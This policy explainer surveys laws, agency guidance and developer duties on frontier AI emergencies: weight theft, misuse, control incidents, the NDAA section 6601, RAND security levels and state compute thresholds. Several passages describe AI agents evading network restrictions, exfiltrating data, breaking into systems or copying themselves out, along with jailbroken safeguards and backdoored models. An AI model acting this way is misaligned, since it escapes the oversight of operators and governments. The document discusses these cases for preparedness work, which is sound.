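# Government Readiness Frameworks for Advanced AI Security Risks

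## What readiness for AI security emergencies means

Readiness, or preparedness, for an AI security emergency is the ability, built before the emergency, to detect it, decide who acts, and act in time. It concerns only frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and events that could do grave harm within hours or weeks, too fast for a government to pass a law or hire specialists once they begin. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government and private companies to include AI in existing incident response doctrine (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

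### Readiness, prevention and regulation

Prevention makes an emergency less likely, while readiness limits the damage once one starts. For a data center, prevention includes a lock, and readiness includes an alarm, an official who answers it and a legal power to cut off the machines.

Writers on the subject don't always separate readiness from prevention. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US federal government, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) define preparedness as efforts to predict, detect or prevent time-sensitive emergencies. Their reason for including prevention is clearest for the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, and no government can recall the copy, so they argue that most of the preparation for a theft has to happen before it. That seems right, so rules on guarding weights belong with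 readiness, even though they are prevention in the ordinary sense.

General AI regulation also differs from emergency readiness. Much of it deals with harms, such as biased hiring software or misuse of personal data, that build up over many small decisions without a clear starting point at which somebody must act. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies heavily on this distinction. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues for preparing the government without what it calls onerous regulation, by building three capacities: awareness of what new models can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. This is partly to avoid a backlash, since CNAS expects an AI disaster that catches the government unprepared to set AI back by decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

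The separation is only partial. A government can't monitor dangers that only a few companies can see unless those companies share information, and CNAS doubts that voluntary sharing will last as companies have more to lose by being open. It recommends that officials plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Such a requirement would be a preparedness duty, a legal obligation to have plans, people, powers or safeguards in place before harm occurs. This is a form of regulation, but it applies only to a small group of companies and a short list of catastrophes.

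### Three kinds of emergency

The first kind of emergency that laws and plans address is theft or sabotage of a model. An intruder or insider copies the weights, or tampers with the model so that it later misbehaves. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a US developer has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues developing the model without the safeguards.

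Deliberate misuse, which does not require theft, means using a model to mount a cyberattack or to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As an example, Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The model has safeguards meant to block questions about biological weapons, but users find a way around them.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduced the term "control incident" for something milder. The guidance is for organizations that train or test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the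 limits its operator set. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. NSA (2026) gives the examples of agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit a flaw to break into a system. The break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026 fits the definition of a control incident. An agent that makes one unauthorized payment before an engineer stops it a minute later would also fit, though this is far less serious than loss of control.

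"Uninstructed" excludes an agent that obeys commands an attacker has hidden in a web page. The agencies count that agent as instructed and don't treat its behavior as the primary cause of a control incident. The category of an emergency therefore depends on its cause, which may be unknown in the first hours. One kind of emergency can also turn into another. In one version of the scenario above, the stolen model eventually escapes the thieves' control too.

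### The public bodies involved

Five bodies appear repeatedly in the laws and plans, and two of them recently renamed their AI work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Official documents since then often use "SI" where older ones use "AI", but Giella found in December that some agencies still used the old term (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

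- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on the security of the government's most sensitive systems. Its AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to defend their networks.
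- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for national security risks and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer.
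- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the rules that the EU's AI Act sets for makers of general-purpose models.

CAISSI has had three names in under two years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI (NIST, 2025). Its job is to be the industry's main point of contact in government, and it works through unclassified tests and voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CNAS wanted it to lead the whole government's work on AI risks, but it looks weak for that role. In November 2026 the Associated Press described it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials there had also been asked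 to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### One emergency, worked through

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company finds a frontier model running on machines that a new customer has rented. The model's developer has not released it and did not put it there. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this case in which the model has copied itself out, as part of a method for planning from many invented scenarios. Leaving the cause open is more instructive, because on the first day nobody knows whether a thief took the weights or the model moved them without instruction.

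An AI security emergency could easily go unnoticed. A cloud company knows that a customer is paying for chips, but it can't tell from the bill whose model runs on them. The model's developer is more likely to notice a problem, provided it monitors what leaves its own network. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway and to watch especially closely any channels through which someone or something could copy the model's weights. The government is less able to detect an emergency itself. Wasil and colleagues write that it might learn of one through intercepted communications between foreign actors, regular interviews with developers' staff, whistleblowers, model tests or public forums. Several of these depend on people choosing to talk, and in the paper's loss-of-control scenario, the worried employees don't know whom to contact.

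The next step is notifying the authorities, which may or may not be mandatory. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The broadest US federal reporting duty for cyber incidents comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Under its planned rule, critical infrastructure companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was not finalized in September and was still awaiting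 White House review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, reporting to CISA under that law is voluntary. Some states and the EU have their own reporting duties for frontier developers.

It is even less clear who takes charge after the call. The closest thing to a procedure is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, of which CISA (2024) issued a revised draft. It divides the work into four lines of effort: helping the victim protect its systems (asset response), pursuing the attacker (threat response), intelligence support, and the victim's own response. CISA says the plan is a flexible structure, not a step-by-step manual, because every incident differs. That is reasonable for an ordinary hack, but if the model copied itself, there may be no attacker to pursue, and threat response would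 have no obvious target. Roles outside government are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a workshop held in May, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

Readiness also depends on what officials may lawfully order. The developer can shut down its own copies, but the rented machines belong to a cloud company, which can close the account and very likely would if an agency asked. Legal power matters when a company refuses, or wants the protection of an order before it cuts off a paying customer. Mengesha and colleagues name access to compute providers (the companies that rent out computing) and mandated shutdown, both of which this case calls for. Wasil and colleagues go further in their own loss-of-control scenario, where the government would stop the model's development, secure its weights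 and convene experts, all within 48 hours. Stopping development means telling a private company to halt otherwise legal work, and an unwilling company would ask which law allows that. An order to a US cloud company also does little about machines in another country or a second copy on a thief's hard drive.

CISA has held a four-hour tabletop exercise with private companies, a discussion in which participants work through an invented emergency. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the scenario as a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, with participants looking for ways to share information and work together. The exercise is useful preparation for the phone calls in this case, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could find and switch off an unauthorized copy of a frontier model.

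### What binds whom

Whether an expectation to act is mandatory or only advisory depends on the type of document that sets it, and this distinction mattered in much of the example.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind private companies, and courts enforce it until the legislature changes it. Many US statutes leave the details to an agency, which writes them into a rule, and the duty may not apply until the rule is final. CIRCIA has been in that state for four years. (An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, is a law in its own right and binds companies directly.)

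An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The super intelligence order applies only to agencies. It changes their vocabulary and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An order can reach companies only by drawing on a power that a statute already grants. President Biden's 2023 AI order used a defense production law to make developers of the largest models report their plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement. An administration can also rename or redirect CAISI at will, because no law establishes the center. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as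 reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Guidance is agency advice that nobody has to follow, though it can become more binding if government contracts require it or courts come to treat it as ordinary care. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) covers both the super intelligence order and a self-regulation framework that technology executives signed at the White House the same day. Neither document gave an agency any power to make a developer do anything, though the ceremony may have made them look like one policy. Mengesha and colleagues are skeptical of voluntary promises because developers publish different danger thresholds, outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, and rivals' progress pushes each company to carry on.

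### Five questions for a legal text

Statutes vary in how much they require. A document's demands depend mostly on who bears the duty, what triggers it, what that party must do, how it shows that it has complied, and what happens if it fails. The table compares CIRCIA and the October guidance on these five points.

| Question | CIRCIA, once its rule is final | Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|
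| Who bears the duty? | Critical infrastructure companies that the rule covers | Nobody; the intended readers are organizations training or evaluating highly capable agents |
| What triggers it? | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Preparation starts before any incident; response follows a control incident or near-miss |
| What must they do? | Report to CISA within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Ten suggested practices, from technical controls and drills to notifying the government |
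| How do they show compliance? | By filing the report | No required filing; the agencies suggest working with outside auditors |
| What happens if they fail? | CISA can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can go to court to enforce it | No penalty |

The guidance covers far more of what a developer would need in an emergency, but only the statute carries a consequence. Neither neatly fits the case of the model on the rented machines. If a thief copied the weights, the developer has suffered a cyber incident but not a control incident. If the model copied itself, that is a control incident, and whether it is also a reportable cyber incident depends on the wording of the final rule and on what the model broke into in the process. A developer that waits to find out which of these happened before calling anyone could use up most of its 72 hours.

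## US law on protecting advanced models from theft

In June 2025, four members of Congress proposed requiring the National Security Agency (NSA) to plan in detail how to protect advanced AI models from theft. In December 2025, Congress enacted a much less demanding requirement in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual US defense policy law. Both texts impose duties only on the NSA, so a company could ignore all of the agency's advice without violating either one.

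### The AI Security Playbook

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, in the House on June 11, 2025. The bill would have required the NSA's director to develop an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for defending "covered AI technologies" from theft.

The bill covered systems according to how dangerous they were and set no threshold for computing power or revenue. A system counted if it had critical capabilities that the director judged would pose a grave national security threat if the system were stolen. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as cyber offense, chemical and biological matters, persuasion and self-improvement. A definition like this doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer chips. However, no company could tell from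 the text whether its own model qualified, though that would matter more in a law that gave companies duties.

The bill also defined theft broadly, covering a model's weights, its architecture (its design), and the core insights behind its training. The definition included theft through hacking, insiders, misuse of a model's public interface, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. It covered only theft by nation-states or other actors with large resources.

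The playbook had five required elements:

- weaknesses at advanced data centers and developers, especially ones that ordinary computer systems don't share
- the components and know-how that would most help a thief to build similar systems
- strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats
- the levels of security, if any, that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI
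- an analysis of that involvement, including a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment

The study of a government project was the most unusual part. It had to consider the protection of model weights, staff vetting and security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence, and contingency and emergency response plans. The bill didn't authorize anyone to start the project. But if a president suddenly concluded that private companies couldn't protect a certain model, the study would have provided a worked-out option to consider, including slow steps such as getting security clearances for the researchers.

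A separate clause stated that the fourth element did not authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action. That clause applied only to the fourth element, but the rest of the bill gave the NSA no power over companies either. Even if the playbook had described government-level protection as necessary for a model, the model's developer could have refused it.

To write the playbook, the NSA would have had to review developers' safety policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit facilities where companies build AI. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure models against nation-states. RAND, a nonprofit research organization whose work on the subject is discussed below, fits that description. The NSA director would have had to give the two congressional intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment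 and a final report within 270 days, with a public version.

### From playbook to guidance

The House intelligence committee included the playbook in its own annual bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which it reported in November 2025. The committee kept the study of a government project but gave the NSA more time, with reports due after 180 days and one year. It also cut the playbook's most direct reference to an emergency, "contingency and emergency response plans", from the list of things the study had to consider.

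Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced the Senate version, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, that same month. It replaced the playbook with "security guidance" and dropped both the government project and the question of when the government should step in. But it was broader in other ways, covering sabotage as well as theft, and the whole AI supply chain, including training data and computing environments. According to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Kelly's office, the bill would establish "contingency plans" for advanced AI, but the bill's text doesn't mention any. The closest provision calls for strategies to respond to and recover from cyber threats.

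President Trump signed the NDAA on December 18, 2025. Its section 6601, "Artificial Intelligence security guidance" (2025), is worded much like the Senate bill but leaves out most of the provisions that would have let Congress check on the work.

| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Playbook against theft | Guidance against theft and sabotage | Guidance against theft, which must also consider sabotage |
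| Attackers | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries |
| AI covered | Systems whose theft the director judges a grave national security threat | Same test | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
| Safeguards named | Weight protection, vetting, access control, counterintelligence and emergency plans, all within the project study | Weight protection, vetting, network access control, counterintelligence | None |
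| Government-run project | Must describe one | No mention | No mention |
| Contact with developers | "Shall" engage | "Shall" engage | "May" collaborate, on a voluntary basis |
| Unclassified version | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

The law still says that the director "shall" identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary, and strategies for defense and recovery. The director also "shall publish" the guidance but doesn't have to update it. Publishing here can mean sharing a classified document with whichever companies and agencies the director thinks appropriate.

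Section 6601 amends FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center"), which sets no deadline for the guidance. Its only deadline gave the director 90 days to set up the Center. Congress passed Section 6504 in December 2024, so the 90 days ended about nine months before the guidance became one of the Center's functions. The only report to Congress in Section 6504 concerns closing the Center, which the director may do from December 2027, after explaining the reasons to the intelligence committees at least six months ahead.

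There is a case for the looser version. A fixed date can produce a thin document written just to meet it, and companies may talk more freely to an agency that can't compel them. The narrower list of attackers is also defensible, since the NSA knows far more than a commercial security firm about foreign intelligence services but has much less of an advantage on ordinary criminal gangs. But without a date or a report, Congress has little basis for calling the NSA late. If H.R. 3919's timetable had survived, the final report would have been due on September 14, 2026. Under the Senate's timetable, it would be due on December 18, 2026.

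Section 6601's narrow range of attackers also leaves a gap in the case of the unknown model on rented machines. The section plainly covers a foreign state that stole the weights, but it doesn't clearly cover a criminal group and doesn't address a model that copied itself out. Many of the same security measures would help in all three situations, but an agency that follows the text closely has no reason to study models that copy themselves out.

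### What the NSA has published since

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the NSA has written the guidance, because a classified version would satisfy the law. The agency's known public releases from 2026 cover related subjects, but none appears to be a general guide to protecting model weights from foreign states.

In March 2026, the NSA issued guidance on the AI supply chain, the closest match to one of the law's required elements. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes it as covering data, models, software, hardware and outside services, with risks such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). In April, the NSA joined Australian and other agencies in advice on adopting AI agents safely. The October guidance addresses control incidents rather than theft.

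In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It requires one or more user accounts but no access to the weights. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several routes, including proxy services that hide a user's location, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one.

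H.R. 3919 would have counted this as theft, because its definition included the exploitation of public interfaces. Section 6601 uses the term "technology theft" without defining it. It also requires a nation-state adversary, and the advisory says only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies evidently didn't need section 6601 to publish the advisory, but the case shows how much the absence of H.R. 3919's definitions could matter if anyone had to decide what the NSA's duty includes.

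On December 8, 2026, the NSA said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies and that it is working with the companies to counter the threat, as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. Private briefings may well be more useful to a security team than a public manual, but they are harder for new or smaller developers to get, and outsiders can't evaluate them.

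### Five levels of security

The best public account of what such guidance could contain is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It catalogs dozens of ways to steal weights, which range, according to RAND's summary, from "basic social engineering schemes" (tricking an employee) to "a military takeover". Its main contribution is a scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

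| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
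| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level on the scale describes a kind of attacker, so a company can't reach a level simply by buying the right products. It has to show that a team with that attacker's resources would probably fail. The scale can also be used to specify how much security a given model needs. A model of little use to a foreign army may be secure enough at SL3, while one that could help design a pathogen may not be. Section 6601's "nation-state adversaries" correspond to SL4 and SL5, where ordinary commercial security falls short.

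Some early steps are cheap. A developer can keep weights on fewer machines, let fewer employees read them, and pay outside experts to attempt a theft. It can also harden the interface to the model so that staff and customers can send it questions but not copy it. Higher security levels need strict programs against insider threats and confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. At SL5, the measures include networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Because a frontier model's weights are an enormous file, a low enough limit would make a theft take months instead of minutes, giving guards time to notice.

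In 2024 no developer could reach SL5, and RAND's researchers thought this would take years and help from the national security agencies. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need investments "starting today" and well beyond what companies were then on course to make. AI has improved quickly since, so the lack of a deadline in section 6601 is a bigger problem for SL5 than for the cheap measures. A developer can cut its access list in a week but has to order new chips and buildings years ahead.

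Later work has gone in two directions. One is engineering. A group of security specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working out designs for the top level, so that developers could build it if they needed to. The other concerns how to get companies to comply. A later RAND report sets out four possible models:

- the government enforces standards for high-risk developers
- the government authorizes developers that want to sell to federal agencies
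- an industry consortium certifies its members
- companies regulate themselves, with the government supplying standards, intelligence and technical help

Section 6601 is a version of the last and weakest model. The NDAA's provisions for defense suppliers move some way toward the second.

### Security requirements for defense suppliers

The Defense Department can require security from its suppliers without a new regulatory law by writing conditions into its contracts. Two sections of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act build on this power. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of all the AI the department uses. The policy must cover data poisoning, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026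 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 directs the department to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the framework required by section 1513, which must scale with risk and address insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. The framework must also include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, values these rules partly because an insider or outside attacker could deliberately train a military model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal.

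A supplier that breaks these contract requirements can lose the contract, a consequence that the NSA's guidance lacks. But the requirements cover only the systems that the department uses, and they don't apply to a developer that sells nothing to it. A company could meet them for its military product and keep a more capable, unreleased model in a less secure building. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed further reporting requirements for large defense AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

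### What protection costs

Security measures slow research. Engineers at a frontier developer run experiments on the weights all day, and each approval or isolated network adds waiting time. Vetting staff delays hiring and may exclude good researchers, many of whom are foreign citizens. Serving a product to millions of customers requires copies of the weights in many data centers, each of which is another place to defend.

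Whether strict security is worth the slowdown it causes depends on what a thief would gain. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. Suppose that a thief who steals the newest model gains that much time, and that strict security slows the developer by a tenth, an invented figure. The developer then loses about five weeks a year. If only the length of the lead matters, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a successful theft by roughly 12 to 17 percentage points. A cut that large seems quite plausible for a developer that several states are actively targeting. If security slowed the developer by a third, the required cut would be about 40 to 57 points, which would make strict security much harder to justify.

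The calculation leaves out misuse, which is probably the better reason for strict security. If a stolen model can help someone make a biological weapon, the damage doesn't depend on who is ahead in research. The calculation also leaves out distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, so some of the lead will be lost even if the weights are perfectly secured.

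The Cipher Brief piece argues that the theft of unreleased models is the greater danger. If so, a developer can get much of the benefit at lower cost by putting its strictest protection around those models, which have no customers and can be kept in one or two places. But strict protection also slows research most there, because engineers are still changing the models. That is a strong reason to build the secure facility before the model that needs it, since retrofitting would interrupt the work at its most valuable stage.

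Developers will tend to spend too little on security because they bear its whole cost but only part of the harm from a theft. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its American rivals. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that lab security should be a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Public funding for secure facilities could satisfy both positions. Section 6601 lets the NSA provide computing resources to its partners but does not fund developers' security.

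Voluntary cooperation can also slow research. Earlier reports claimed that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, but the agency did not say whether it had, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it did, an informal request with no published reasons may have delayed more research than section 6601 has so far.

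### Preparedness inside the Defense Department

The FY2026 NDAA also gives the Defense Department two duties. Section 1533 creates a cross-functional team, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to assess the department's AI models. The team must develop a standard framework for evaluating the models the department already uses, and guidelines for those it may buy. This work is partly routine quality control, but it also means the department will already have people who know how to test a model if a crisis requires it.

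Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human experts across most fields. Apollo Research notes that the committee must also consider how commanders would keep oversight of a mission and how humans could override the AI. It regards the section as potentially very important for preventing loss of control. However, the committee produces policy and strategy, and Section 1535 doesn't require it to rehearse an emergency. A policy on human override is of limited use until someone has tested it in practice.

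*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Harrigan of North Carolina filed in June for the FY2027 NDAA, would have filled that gap by creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the same chief AI officer. Among other duties, the department would have run wargames and tabletop exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis. It would then have written response plans for those scenarios, covering coordination with AI developers, companies that run large computing clusters, and other officials. Finally, it would have looked for gaps in its legal authorities, relationships and staff that could stop it from carrying out the plans.

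This work program closely follows a definition of readiness. For example, an exercise shows that an official would want to cut off a cluster's power, the plan lists whom to call, and the search for gaps establishes whether the official has the legal power to order it. The sequence matters because a department that lists its legal powers without scenarios in mind can easily miss the one it will need.

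The amendment also restored material that had been dropped from the playbook. It would have required the department to assess the value of running its own centralized, highly secure project to develop AGI, and it again listed "contingency and emergency response plans" among the topics. The department would also have had to prepare strategies for protecting model weights and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for handling nuclear secrets.

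Unlike section 6601, Harrigan's amendment had strong reporting provisions. The Secretary of Defense would have reported to the armed services committees within 180 days and then every year. The chief AI officer would have set measurable benchmarks for each duty and explained any that the office missed. At least half of the technical staff would have needed graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. The amendment's weakness was the number of tasks it gave the office. It also called for a unit to track Chinese military AI, a program of countermeasures, and training for every general and admiral, so the office could easily have put the exercises last.

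Harrigan's initiative doesn't appear where he proposed to put it, at the end of subtitle B of title II, on research and development. The House Armed Services Committee released the bill on December 8, 2026, in a version that *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls final. In the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), subtitle B runs from section 211 to section 238, and none of its headings mentions an AGI initiative. The nearest is a pilot program on automated data security for AI systems. Some of Harrigan's duties could survive elsewhere in the bill, because negotiators sometimes move a provision or fold part of it into another section, and the bill has a separate intelligence division.

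The bill is not yet law. The House and Senate each released a version on December 8, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Unless the AGI initiative appears in another part of the final text, the department's most specific duty to prepare for advanced AI will still be the previous year's steering committee.

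## What developers must prepare, and which developers are covered

Frontier developers' duties come mostly from the EU's AI Act and from laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, one in each state. The state laws apply to companies that train the most capable models, and the AI Act covers many of the same companies. All four laws require developers to plan for very large harms. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of security, while the state laws don't set a required level.

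### Coverage thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward this total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure.

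SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests. New York's first version combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the computing had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements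 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois act covers companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Act has no revenue test, so a startup with no customers can have the same duties as Google.

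### Estimating training computation

A simple formula gives a good estimate of how much computation a training run will take:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model runs forward to predict the next token, which takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition), then backward to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four. Many frontier models use only part of their network for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

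Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

This model is just above the threshold in the three states. With half the tokens, the total would be 5.4 × 10^25, which is below the states' threshold but more than five times the EU's. The developer would then have to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties but would have no duties under the state laws for this model.

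Later training could still push the smaller run over the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. In reinforcement learning, a model generates text and then learns from the scores that text receives. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If regulators count both, the total would cross the threshold after about 19 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

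California and New York also cover a developer that has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold. Coverage can therefore begin before the model is finished. This makes sense for a duty to secure weights, because a thief can copy them partway through training.

### What computation and revenue miss

Computation is a practical criterion because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. A criterion based on ability, like the one in H.R. 3919, would track the danger more closely, but developers would learn much later whether the law applied to them, because dangerous abilities often become clear only when somebody tests the finished model.

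Computation is an imperfect test of danger because danger depends on much else. Better data and training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. Distillation is an even larger gap, because it can give a small model much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The state laws also cover only models with general uses, so a model trained solely to design proteins or viruses would fall outside them however dangerous it was. As chips get cheaper, though, more models will exceed 10^26, including some well behind the frontier.

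California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature can act on the recommendations. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

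The revenue test limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup could raise several billion dollars, sell nothing and train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without becoming a "large" developer. The test also lags, since a company that passes $500 million in revenue during 2026 does not count as large until January 2027.

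In all three states, smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report when they release a model, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. But the main civil penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

### What is in force

The table shows where the four laws stood in December 2026.

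| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; models already on the market by August 2, 2027 |
| Security of weights | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own "in detail" | Developer describes its own | "Adequate" level required |
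| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the code of practice calls for outside evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, under a separate EU directive |
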